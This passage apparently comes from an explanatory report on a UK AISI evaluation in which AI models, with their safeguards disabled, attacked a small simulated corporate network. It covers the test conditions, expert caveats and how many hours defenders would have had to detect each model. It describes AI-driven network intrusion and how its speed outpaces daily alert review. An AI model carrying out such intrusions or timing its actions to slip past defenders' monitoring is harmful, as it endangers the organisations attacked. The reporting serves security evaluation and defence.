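Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small and used no cloud services. Repeating the test 12 times on the same network shows that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably defeat that network, but not how it would do on others. However, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks many real companies may be less secure than the simulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*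 (2026).

The network had no security team and no AI system to investigate alerts, so the models could keep experimenting for as long as they needed. The results are good evidence that strong settings and automatic protection may only delay a capable attacker who is already inside. AISI ran no comparison with active defenders, so the results don't show that monitoring would have stopped the models. Haigh said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

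Defenders would have had a median of 15.4 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and cut it off, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A team that reviews its alerts once a day might have caught GPT-6 Astra but could easily have missed GPT-6.2 Astra.
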